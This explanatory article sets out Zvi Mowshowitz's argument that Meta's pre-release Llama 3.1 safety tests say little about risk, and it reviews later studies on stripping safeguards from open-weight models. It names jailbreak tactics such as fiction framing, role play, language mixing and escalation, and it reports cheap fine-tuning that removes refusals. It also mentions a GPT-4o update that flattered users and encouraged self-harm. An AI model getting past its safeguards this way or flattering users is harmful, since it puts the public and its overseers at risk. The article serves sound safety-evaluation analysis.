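# Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that Meta's pre-release tests of Llama say little about risk

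## Meta's reasons for releasing Llama's weights, 2023 to July 2024

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta has offered for download since 2023. When Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who blogs about AI, argued in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that the public could learn little about the model's dangers from Meta's safety tests. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards or add to its abilities, so tests of the original model don't cover what people can do with it afterwards. Mowshowitz was at least 99% confident that Llama 3.1 was safe enough, but he objected to the tests and to a policy of releasing ever stronger models based on similar tests.

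### Weights, training and control

A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input text into output text. The developer sets the weights through training. Anyone who has the file and the necessary hardware can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the licence restricts their use. Meta calls Llama "open source", but Mowshowitz prefers "open weights" because Meta doesn't disclose many details of its work.

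*LLAMA 2*, by Meta researchers Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), describes the stages of training for the second generation of the model. Meta first trained it on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text, which took about 1.7 million hours of processor time for the largest version. This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse any.

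The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Meta showed the model sample requests paired with good replies, then had people compare its answers and trained it towards the ones they preferred. Meta named the resulting instruction-tuned model Llama 2-Chat. One of the samples pairs a request for a brutal, foul-mouthed "roast" of the user with a polite refusal. Safety training uses examples like this to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

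A model's safeguards are its safety training and any filters its host places around it. Safety training changes the weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo it with a few more rounds of fine-tuning, at small cost. The base model has had no safety training, so someone who starts from it has nothing to undo. Someone running a private copy can also leave out the filters.

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep the weights of their leading models on computers they control, and customers send text over the internet and get text back. The host can screen that traffic, retrain the model when someone finds a weakness, close an account or withdraw the model. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own machines. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, said that OpenAI can shut down an obviously malicious version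 of its GPT-4o model, but Meta cannot do the same with Llama. Meta can publish a safer successor, but anyone who has already downloaded the old model can keep using it.

### The releases

| Release | Date | Sizes (billions of weights) | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Base |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Base and instruction-tuned |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8, 70 | Base and instruction-tuned |
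| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | Base and instruction-tuned |

The weights of the first Llama soon appeared on the message board 4chan, and some accounts trace Meta's open strategy to that "accidental" leak. Mowshowitz thinks the way Meta had released the model made a leak certain. Meta then released Llama 2 to the general public for research and commercial use. Touvron and colleagues wrote that open release, "when done safely", would be a net benefit to society. Meta did delay a 34-billion-weight version because it had lacked the time to red-team it, which means having people try to make the model behave harmfully.

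Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, up from 2 trillion. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, noted that a larger version still to come might be the first openly licensed model in the class of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. Mowshowitz judged that larger version, Llama 3.1 405B, to be a little behind the best closed models and probably the best open-weight model of its size.

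### The case for developers and for Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter alongside Llama 3.1 titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That ‘Open Source AI’ Is The Path Forward* (2024) carried Meta's summary, in which the company calls openness good for developers, Meta and the world.

On this account, developers want models they own. They can fine-tune an open-weight model or distil it, which means training a smaller model on its output. They can also keep their data in-house and avoid depending on a supplier. Mowshowitz accepted much of this and listed cost, privacy and freedom of action among the real advantages of open models. He was more sceptical of the claim that running Llama oneself would cost half as much as paying for GPT-4o. He quoted Alyssa Vance, who pointed out that the saving depends on having millions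 of dollars of dedicated hardware, a full-time engineering team and dozens of simultaneous users around the clock.

Zuckerberg had explained Meta's own interest more fully three months earlier in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on the same day as Llama 3. Apple had repeatedly stopped Meta from launching features on the iPhone, and he did not want a few AI companies to have the same power over what Meta could build. He also expected outsiders to improve what Meta gave away. Meta had once published its designs for servers and data centres, the industry standardised on them, and prices fell, which saved Meta billions of dollars. He thought it could save billions more if outsiders found a way to run Llama 10% more cheaply. Meta earns its money from its apps, and it does not publish Instagram's code. He conceded that the financial case for releasing Llama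 would change if the model itself became the product.

The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports a less flattering explanation from doubters, that Meta came late to AI and hoped to open up the field with a free product. Mowshowitz saw a contradiction in Zuckerberg's saying both that Meta can give Llama away because others have models as strong, and that Meta must build it at great expense to avoid depending on others. The two claims are consistent if the other strong models are all closed, because Meta then needs its own model and loses little by sharing it. These motives explain why Meta would want to find that release is safe, but they have no bearing on whether it is.

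### The safety case and the replies

Zuckerberg bases much of the letter on a comparison with Linux, the free operating system whose code anyone can read and improve. He expects AI to develop the same way, and he draws a safety argument from the comparison. He divides harms into unintentional ones, where a system does damage that nobody sought, and intentional ones, where somebody uses it to do damage. He argues that open models are safer against unintentional harm because many outsiders can examine them. He had told Patel in April that more people test open software and find its security holes, and that banks, hospitals and governments all get the fixes.

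Mowshowitz grants that scrutiny is an advantage overall, but he argues that Linux gets safer because its users want their own systems to be safe, and what protects one user generally protects the rest. A Linux failure mostly hurts the user it happens to, and there is time to fix it and try again. Some users of an AI model, though, want it to be unsafe, or will not give anything up for the safety of strangers. The comparison with Linux seems weakest here. A bank installs a security patch because it does not want to be robbed, but someone who has removed a model's refusals has no reason to install a version that restores them.

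Mowshowitz also thinks the division of harms leaves out those that arise from people following their own incentives, without anyone intending harm or making a mistake. His example is competition that pushes people to give their AI systems increasing authority and remove humans from decisions. Once everyone has the models, he sees no way to limit that pressure except by monitoring every computer.

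Zuckerberg relies on large actors to check intentional harm by individuals and small groups. He argues that if everyone has similar models, the institutions with the most computing power can run them at the greatest scale, and he cites Meta's policing of its own social networks as a precedent. Mowshowitz thinks the precedent supports the opposite conclusion, because Meta holds its ground, to the extent that it does, by having better tools than its attackers, and giving both sides the same model removes that lead. He finds no argument in the letter for why equal tools should favour the defender.

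Zuckerberg's remarks in April lend this reply some support. He told Patel that a weaker AI attacking a system protected by a stronger one will succeed less often. This argument assumes the defender has the stronger AI. When Patel asked whether biological weapons work like that, Zuckerberg said he did not know that everything in the world did, and he suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training. Who is right depends on the kind of attack. In computer security, a defender with more machines can search its own code for flaws before an attacker finds them, so the extra machines help even when both sides have equally good models. It is much harder to say who would do the same against a new pathogen, or how extra computing power would produce and distribute a vaccine in time.

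Zuckerberg argues that China is good at espionage and would steal the weights of closed models anyway, so the United States would give up the benefits of openness without protecting anything. Mowshowitz agrees that security at AI companies was woefully inadequate, but concludes that they should improve it. He quotes Arthur Breitman's observation that China has failed to copy several key military technologies. He also quotes the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, who says that a thief exploits stolen technology in secret, while publication gives it to the whole world, including groups that could never have stolen it. Heim adds that weights are easier to guard than ideas or code, because a file of hundreds of gigabytes is hard to steal unnoticed.

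Mowshowitz also argues that someone who truly believed no model could be kept from an enemy would have reason to stop dangerous models from being built at all, and that Zuckerberg does not draw this conclusion.

A case from later that year shows that others can use published weights without stealing them. Fortune (2024) cites a Reuters report that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence, on a year-old version of Llama. Meta had not given permission, but its licence did not stop them. It is unclear how much they gained from Llama, since they might otherwise have used another model. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, was concerned instead that China's open models would become the world's standard if America held back its own.

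In April, Zuckerberg seemed to feel most strongly about his remaining reason, the concentration of power. He told Patel that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company holding a uniquely powerful AI than about AI being widespread. He returned to this concern in a 2026 essay, which Platformer criticised for recasting AI safety as a matter of how power is distributed. Mowshowitz had answered in 2024 that hardly anyone proposed a world without open models. He said the question was whether to limit how capable an open model may be at a given time, or whether such models should follow ordinary safety rules. His answer addresses the letter's choice between open models and none, but it does less to address the worry about power, because a limit on open models leaves the strongest systems with the few companies that own them.

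### When Meta might not release a model

In April Zuckerberg had told Patel that nobody should be dogmatic about these decisions and that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta made. Meta would keep a model's weights if there were "some qualitative change" in what the model could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract. He said that bad behaviour was acceptable as long as Meta could mitigate it, so Meta should watch for harm that it could not mitigate.

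Patel then raised a difficulty that recurs in Mowshowitz's argument, which is that users can undo mitigations made through fine-tuning. He imagined a model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied, and he accepted that some people acting in bad faith would try to remove the protections. Together, his criterion and this concession set a stricter standard than he seems to have intended. Meta can keep filtering harmful content on its own networks, but it can mitigate nothing on a stranger's computer. A dangerous ability held in check only by safety training therefore already counts as one that Meta cannot mitigate.

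Patel also wished that Meta, like other laboratories, had a written framework naming the findings that would rule out a release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point on existential risk. He said Meta focused on harms it could already see, such as fraud and violence, which he expected to remain the main problem for perhaps two more generations of models.

Mowshowitz thought the July letter had dropped this caution. He wrote that Zuckerberg had earlier sounded like a relative voice of reason, willing to open some models and perhaps not others, but now treated open source as the answer to everything. In his reading, the letter does not mention catastrophic risk, even to deny it, or the fact that a release cannot be reversed. Mowshowitz would have called the whole release a net good if Zuckerberg had endorsed a sensible policy and merely set a higher limit on which models to release openly.

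Mowshowitz allowed for a milder interpretation. A chief executive who has just decided to release a model has little to gain from airing doubts about it, and might still hold back a later one. Zuckerberg's letter was written to win developers over, so it is weak evidence of a change in policy, and he did not withdraw in it what he had told Patel. But Zuckerberg did not name, in either the interview or the letter, any ability that would lead Meta to withhold a model's weights.

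## Mowshowitz's argument about the Llama 3 tests, April to July 2024

Mowshowitz set out the core of his argument in April 2024, when Meta released the two smaller Llama 3 models. Meta left it to developers to add filters, one for what users type and one for what the model answers. In his reading, Meta treated safety as a property of a particular deployment, dependent on the intentions of whoever runs it, rather than a property of the model. He was willing to believe that Meta had developed Llama 3 responsibly if it only meant to offer the model the way OpenAI offers GPT-4, but not if it meant to publish the weights.

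Mowshowitz assumed that Meta's safeguards were good enough for people who use Llama through Meta's own apps. Some of these users will try to talk the model out of its refusals, but he did not blame Meta for that, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not prevent it either. Other people will fine-tune the safeguards away, or download a copy that someone else has fine-tuned. He assumed that Meta had no plan for these people beyond hoping that the model's full abilities were not very dangerous, though he granted that they might not be.

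Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, defend a view close to the one Mowshowitz attributed to Meta. They argue that, with few exceptions, a safety question about a model is meaningful only if it specifies where and how people will use the model. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. If context matters this much, a company that publishes weights has more to test than one that hosts its own model. The host can test the model in the setting where customers will use it, but anyone with public weights can run them on a private computer with no filters.

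### Meta's tests of Llama 3.1

Meta described its safety tests in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical paper released with Llama 3.1 in July. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, by Meta security researchers Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), describes the hacking tests more fully. The most important tests were two uplift tests, which compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without the model.

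Sixty-two Meta employees completed the hacking test. Half were experienced in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no such experience. Each spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer with only a search engine, then an hour on a different computer with the search engine and Llama 3.1 405B. Meta counted how many of four steps each person completed: mapping the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and taking full control of the machine. Meta compared each person's second hour with their first and had no separate control group.

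With the model, novices completed 22% more steps and saved about nine minutes per step, while experts completed 6% fewer steps. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice took full control of a machine in either hour. Results varied so much between people that the test could detect only a large effect, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, so the novices' gain might be chance or a real benefit. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice may have helped them, but some were short of time because the session ran into their meetings.

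The test on chemical and biological weapons did have a control group. Teams of two spent six hours writing a fictitious plan for an attack, from obtaining an agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3.1, which could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success.

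Meta found no significant uplift, either across all the teams or when it analyzed the two model sizes and the two kinds of weapon separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that a preliminary study showed the sample was large enough, but it gives neither the number of teams nor the size of any difference between them, so a reader cannot tell how large an effect the test might have missed. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), published on the day of the release, said that the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for either kind of weapon.

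Two further tests measured what the model could do without a human partner. In one, Llama tried to persuade another language model, playing the victim, to open a malicious attachment or give away secrets. Human graders gave Llama 3.1 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, a little below the 2.90 they gave GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI. In the other, Llama tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack. It found open ports and running services efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed.

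Meta also had a red team attack the model, using only prompts because Meta thought this was closer to real use. The team got harmful answers by framing requests as fiction, giving the model a role to play, mixing languages or escalating a conversation gradually. Meta used what it learned to improve the safety training. Mowshowitz thought that using only prompts did not test real conditions well. Someone who has the weights does not need a clever prompt. Prompts were still enough for Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, who got past the refusals on the day of release and called it "a piece of cake".

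### Which version the testers used

An uplift test can look reassuring just because the model refuses to help. If it refuses every dangerous question, the people who have it will do no better than those who don't, regardless of the model's capabilities. Meta's two papers only partly specify which versions of the model were tested.

| Test | Version of Llama | Additions to the model |
|---|---|---|
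| Hacking, with human participants | "Unmoderated" | None |
| Chemical and biological attack plans | Not stated | Web search, scientific papers, code execution |
| Phishing | Helpful-only | None |
| Ransomware attack without human help | No filters; safety training not stated | Ability to issue commands and read the results |

For the phishing test, Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions of the model, which do not refuse requests, so that safety training would not hide what the model could do. Mowshowitz also asks for such a version, but his reason is that people will have it "when it counts".

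The paper describes the model in the hacking test as "unmoderated", which could mean a helpful-only version or the ordinary instruction-tuned model with Meta's filters switched off. Either way, refusals do not seem to have been the main obstacle. When one participant asked about weaknesses in a type of printer, the model readily listed default passwords and other ways in. The experts quoted in the paper complained that the model was bad at choosing specific exploits and gave help that was too long, but none complained of refusals.

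For the chemical and biological test, Meta lists the tools it gave the model but does not say whether the model could refuse. This is the more serious gap, because safety training teaches models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. A team might still have gotten some help by asking innocent-looking questions about laboratory methods. But if the model did refuse, its safety training may partly explain the lack of uplift, and people who download the weights can remove that training.

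### The argument

Mowshowitz's July argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can take back a model's weights after publication.
2. Anyone who wants a version without safeguards will have one.
3. Users can make that version more capable by fine-tuning it or adding scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts.
4. A test meant to support a release must therefore use a version without safeguards, and ideally testers should also try to strengthen it.

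Mowshowitz summed up his argument as "you must test the thing you are irreversibly causing to exist". He would accept Meta's findings of insignificant uplift only if the testers had used a deliberately unsafe version of Llama, "and even then only partially", because users could later improve the model.

The second premise soon became relevant. The first concrete proposal Mowshowitz saw for using Llama 3.1 405B came from a user who wanted to fine-tune it into a copy of "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he describes as actively misaligned. Nothing suggests that this project would have been dangerous, but it was based on the assumption that users would decide how the model behaved.

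Meta's own researchers supply evidence for the third demand. They cite a Google project called Naptime, which gave language models scaffolding suited to finding software flaws and improved their results by up to 20 times on an earlier version of Meta's hacking benchmark. The researchers had not tried such methods, or fine-tuning, on Llama 3.1, and they warn that attackers who did might have more success. The tools in the chemical and biological test were a form of scaffolding, so Meta partly met this demand there.

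A developer cannot literally meet the demand to test what will exist "in the future", because it cannot try methods that others have yet to invent. It can build the most capable version it knows how to build and leave a margin for later improvement. Mowshowitz does not say how wide that margin should be. He says that testers "need" a version without safeguards, but that a developer would "ideally" also let them add scaffolding and fine-tuning.

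The argument also applies to proposals that developers offer a model through a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights. If the host keeps the safeguards on throughout, the trial period will show how well they work but little about how the model behaves without them.

### How much a passed test can show

An illustration with invented numbers makes it clearer why the choice of version matters. Suppose that 1% of models like Llama are dangerous, and that a harmless model passes the safety test 99% of the time. A dangerous model that refuses harmful requests passes 95% of the time, because its refusals hide what it can do. A helpful-only version of the same model passes only 20% of the time. If *p* is the probability that a dangerous model passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is dangerous once it has passed:

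P(dangerous | pass) = (0.01 × *p*) / (0.01 × *p* + 0.99 × 0.99)

The calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous and 9,900 harmless.

| | Testing the refusing version | Testing the helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Harmless models that pass | 9,801 of 9,900 | 9,801 of 9,900 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 0.96% | 0.20% |
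| Chance of danger after a fail | 4.8% | 45% |

Before the test, the chance that the model was dangerous was 1%. A pass by the refusing version barely changes that chance, while a pass by the helpful-only version cuts it to about 0.2%. Nearly half of the models that fail in the helpful-only version are dangerous, compared with about one in 20 of those that fail in the refusing version, so a failure by the helpful-only version would be a strong reason to delay a release.

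The benefit depends on how much more often harmless models pass than dangerous ones, and testing a version without safeguards does not guarantee a large difference. A small or noisy study can miss a real effect even when the model answers every question. Meta's hacking test had this weakness, so even if "unmoderated" meant helpful-only, a model that gave novices moderate help could have passed.

### His verdict on the model

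Mowshowitz was confident that Llama 3.1 was safe because people had been using models of GPT-4's class for more than a year, and he judged that such models were "essentially safe no matter what". He did not think Meta's tests had demonstrated this. In the illustration, someone who starts out 99% sure that a model is safe is still about 99% sure after the refusing version passes, but almost none of that confidence comes from the test.

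He had reached a similar view in April, before the 405-billion-weight model was out. He put the chance that releasing such a model would be directly safe between 99% and 99.9%, compared with a world where nobody released the weights of a model that strong. The estimate excluded indirect effects, such as pressure on other companies to move faster. He said that Llama 4 was the release he had worried about since Llama 2, and that even Llama 4 would probably be fine.

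He was concerned that Meta would keep releasing stronger models until one was dangerous, and that tests like these would very likely fail to identify it. In the illustration, if the initial chance of danger is 20% instead of 1%, it falls only to about 19% when the refusing version passes, but to about 5% when the helpful-only version passes. A company that releases whatever passes would release the model in either case. Experience with similar models can make up for an uninformative test of a GPT-4-class model, but there is much less experience to draw on when a model is the first of its kind.

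Mowshowitz also saw no strong causal link between the good reasons to think Llama 3.1 was safe and Meta's decision to release it. This claim about Meta's motives is harder to establish than his point about the tests. Meta may have relied on the same general knowledge of similar models that he did. But in its published account, Meta cites the uplift test and its experts' review of the results to support its conclusion that the risk from chemical and biological weapons is low.

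### Objections and replies

Meta also published the base models, which have no safeguards, so users would not always need to remove any. Mowshowitz mentioned the 405B base model in July, and its release strengthens his second premise. But a base model is a poor substitute for a helpful-only version in a test. It does not reliably follow instructions, so a novice might get little from it even if it contained dangerous knowledge. A developer that tested only the base model could underestimate what users would have after some fine-tuning.

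Another objection is that Meta's tests were useful for their intended audience. Many companies that build products on Llama want the safeguards and need to know how well they work. Mowshowitz accepts this and says that in such cases Llama is on an equal footing with closed models. Meta offered these companies Llama Guard 3, a filter that cut harmful answers by 65% on average across its benchmarks. In English, filtering both questions and answers cut harmful answers by 86%, but it also roughly doubled how often the system refused harmless requests. Developers can use these figures to decide which filters to use, but the figures don't measure what happens when a user turns the filters off.

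Joshua Saxe of Meta, who co-wrote *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, gave the company's most direct answer when Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research asked whether the release was good for the world, given how cheaply users could strip a smaller Llama of its safety training. Saxe said that he respected the concern and that Meta "showed our work" by publishing its security tests and a paper about them. This answer has merit, because anyone can run the public automated tests on a modified Llama, and the paper shows that Meta used helpful-only versions in its phishing tests. But outsiders could get results only after the weights were public, which is too late to inform the decision to release them. The paper also covers only computer security.

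Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a criticism much like Mowshowitz's. Its *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) describes Meta's work as "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system" and calls on Congress to set minimum standards for testing. The group gave Meta credit for testing voluntarily, but understood from the technical report that Meta had run the tests for catastrophic risks only on the safest version of the model. This goes further than Mowshowitz, who had only said what he would conclude if the testers lacked an unsafe version. It is also too broad, since the phishing test used helpful-only models and the hacking test may have done so. The group had better support for saying that it saw no evidence of any test of whether Llama could help with biological weapons once its safeguards were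 removed, since neither of Meta's two papers describes such a test.

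## Experiments on modified open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers had shown that users could cheaply remove a Llama model's safeguards before Mowshowitz made this a premise of his argument. In October 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported spending less than $200 to fine-tune Llama 2-Chat 70B until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. In July 2024, the month of the Llama 3.1 release, Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research did much the same to Llama 3 models in minutes, for a few dollars at most.

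Most people who want an open-weight model with its safeguards disabled don't have to make it themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

A model gains most of its knowledge in its main training, while safety training mostly teaches it when to withhold that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

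To remove refusals, an attacker only has to change one behavior that the model applies across many topics, because the knowledge is already there. If the model never learned a subject, the attacker has to find good material and teach the model many separate facts and how they fit together. This takes more data and training, though how much more is disputed.

### The Safety Gap study

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, measured how much difference the safeguards make. The researchers tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and five Qwen 2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 to 72 billion. They compared each instruction-tuned model with copies whose safeguards they had removed.

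Ideally they would have asked realistic dangerous questions and checked the answers against those of experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied the results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a public multiple-choice exam of nearly 4,000 questions. The questions are harmless, but people who can answer them tend to know things that would help with biological, chemical or computer attacks. The researchers counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so refusing could not lower its score. The compliance rate is the share of 1,111 dangerous open-ended questions that a model answered rather than refused, as judged by an automated grader.

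A model that gets 80% of the exam right and complies with 5% of dangerous requests would score 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If someone removed its safeguards and it then complied with 95%, it would score 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The safety gap is the difference, 0.72, even though the model has learned nothing new.

In the biology tests, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely affected it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. The original Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and complied much more often than the other original models.

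The gap grew with model size in both families. At the compliance rates in the example, the gap would be about 0.50 for a model with 55% accuracy and 0.77 for one with 85%. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so testing only those would have shown almost no sign that the larger models knew more. This strongly supports Mowshowitz's complaint about testing the wrong version, and some of the evidence comes from the models he was writing about.

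The scores are less useful as a measure of danger. The biology exam offers four options per question, so a model that guessed at random and complied 95% of the time would score about 0.24. Passing an exam also takes much less ability than helping someone make a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the compliance rate by the accuracy rate could overstate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones.

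Removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Another method, which edits the weights without further training, caused little loss, but the researchers could not apply it to the 405-billion-weight Llama. The study covers only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

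### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI, a competitor of Meta, released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 20 and 120 billion weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how, before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. They object that other developers, including Meta with Llama 3, had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Meta had done more than count refusals, but the objection is otherwise the same as Mowshowitz's.

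The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but no ability to train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and found that it could keep its general abilities. They then trained one version further in biology and web browsing, and another on hacking puzzles.

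OpenAI compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and of its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The biology version took four main tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives further details of the expert scores.

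| Biology test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Modified gpt-oss against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above | Below o3; level with the open models |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below | One point above o3; level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
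| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below o3; above the open models |

The released version scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. The modified version beat the experts, so the zero did not measure the model's knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these tests, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

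The modified model improved much less at hacking. It scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and its gain over the original model was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

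These results only partly support Mowshowitz's premise that users can make a model more capable. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the hacking tasks, there were no refusals to remove, and the original model had already had extensive training in using tools. Outsiders might have more room to improve a model that its developer had trained less thoroughly.

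OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both fields even after this training, and that releasing it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available. The researchers list several reasons why they might have underestimated the model:

- their training sets were small and left out some skills, such as finding unknown flaws in real software;
- their scaffolding was simple;
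- they did not restore the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

However, the researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so the comparison understates what those models could do and probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and the paper has no uplift test with human participants like Meta's. It is therefore good evidence of what the modified model knew, but weaker evidence of how much a novice could do with it.

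In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), Mowshowitz called fine-tuning a "mandatory" part of testing an open model and thought OpenAI had been as responsible "as one could in practice expect". OpenAI had met his demand for a version without safeguards and had seriously tried to strengthen it. It tested a near-final version of gpt-oss with abilities similar to those of the released weights.

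Mowshowitz still called the release a huge mistake, mainly because he expected Chinese companies to learn from the model and catch up faster. He also thought one of the biology results might show a substantial jump over existing open models, despite OpenAI's conclusion.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed a draft of OpenAI's test method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other, a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them with METR. Readers can therefore see the modified model's scores but not the score that would have stopped the release. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had not asked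 it whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning tests of this kind before release.

### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

A defender of open weights could object that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too. In February 2025, FAR.AI reported that it had removed safeguards from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune, as well as from DeepSeek's open-weight R1. If a customer can do this through a paid service, keeping the weights secret is not enough to protect the safeguards.

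The reply is that a company hosting a model can reject harmful training examples and withdraw access after release. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after users and outside testers found that an update had made it flatter people excessively and encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

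This advantage depends on how well the host monitors fine-tuning. Customers can disguise harmful training examples, and Casper and colleagues list detecting them reliably as an unsolved problem. The objection therefore gives closed developers a reason to test modified versions too, as Mowshowitz recommends. The two kinds of release still differ, because a host that misses an attack can limit the damage once it finds out.

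### Tamper-resistant training and data filtering

Developers of open-weight models have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Some add tamper-resistant training after the main training, to make a dangerous ability harder to recover. Inventors of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the safeguards, the best hold for only several hundred steps (updates of the weights). Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

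Filtering out text on a dangerous subject before the main training, so that the model never learns the subject, has worked better than adding safeguards afterward. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biological text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

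The filtered models could still answer questions about the missing subject when the researchers supplied the relevant text, as a search engine would. Adding a safeguard after training helped prevent this, but none of the defences they tried stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.

OpenAI's result with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered some dangerous material and roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. This result may differ from that of O'Brien and colleagues because halving the text on a subject is much milder than trying to remove it.

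In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They found that this gave a better trade-off between losing unwanted abilities and keeping useful ones, and that it worked better in larger models.

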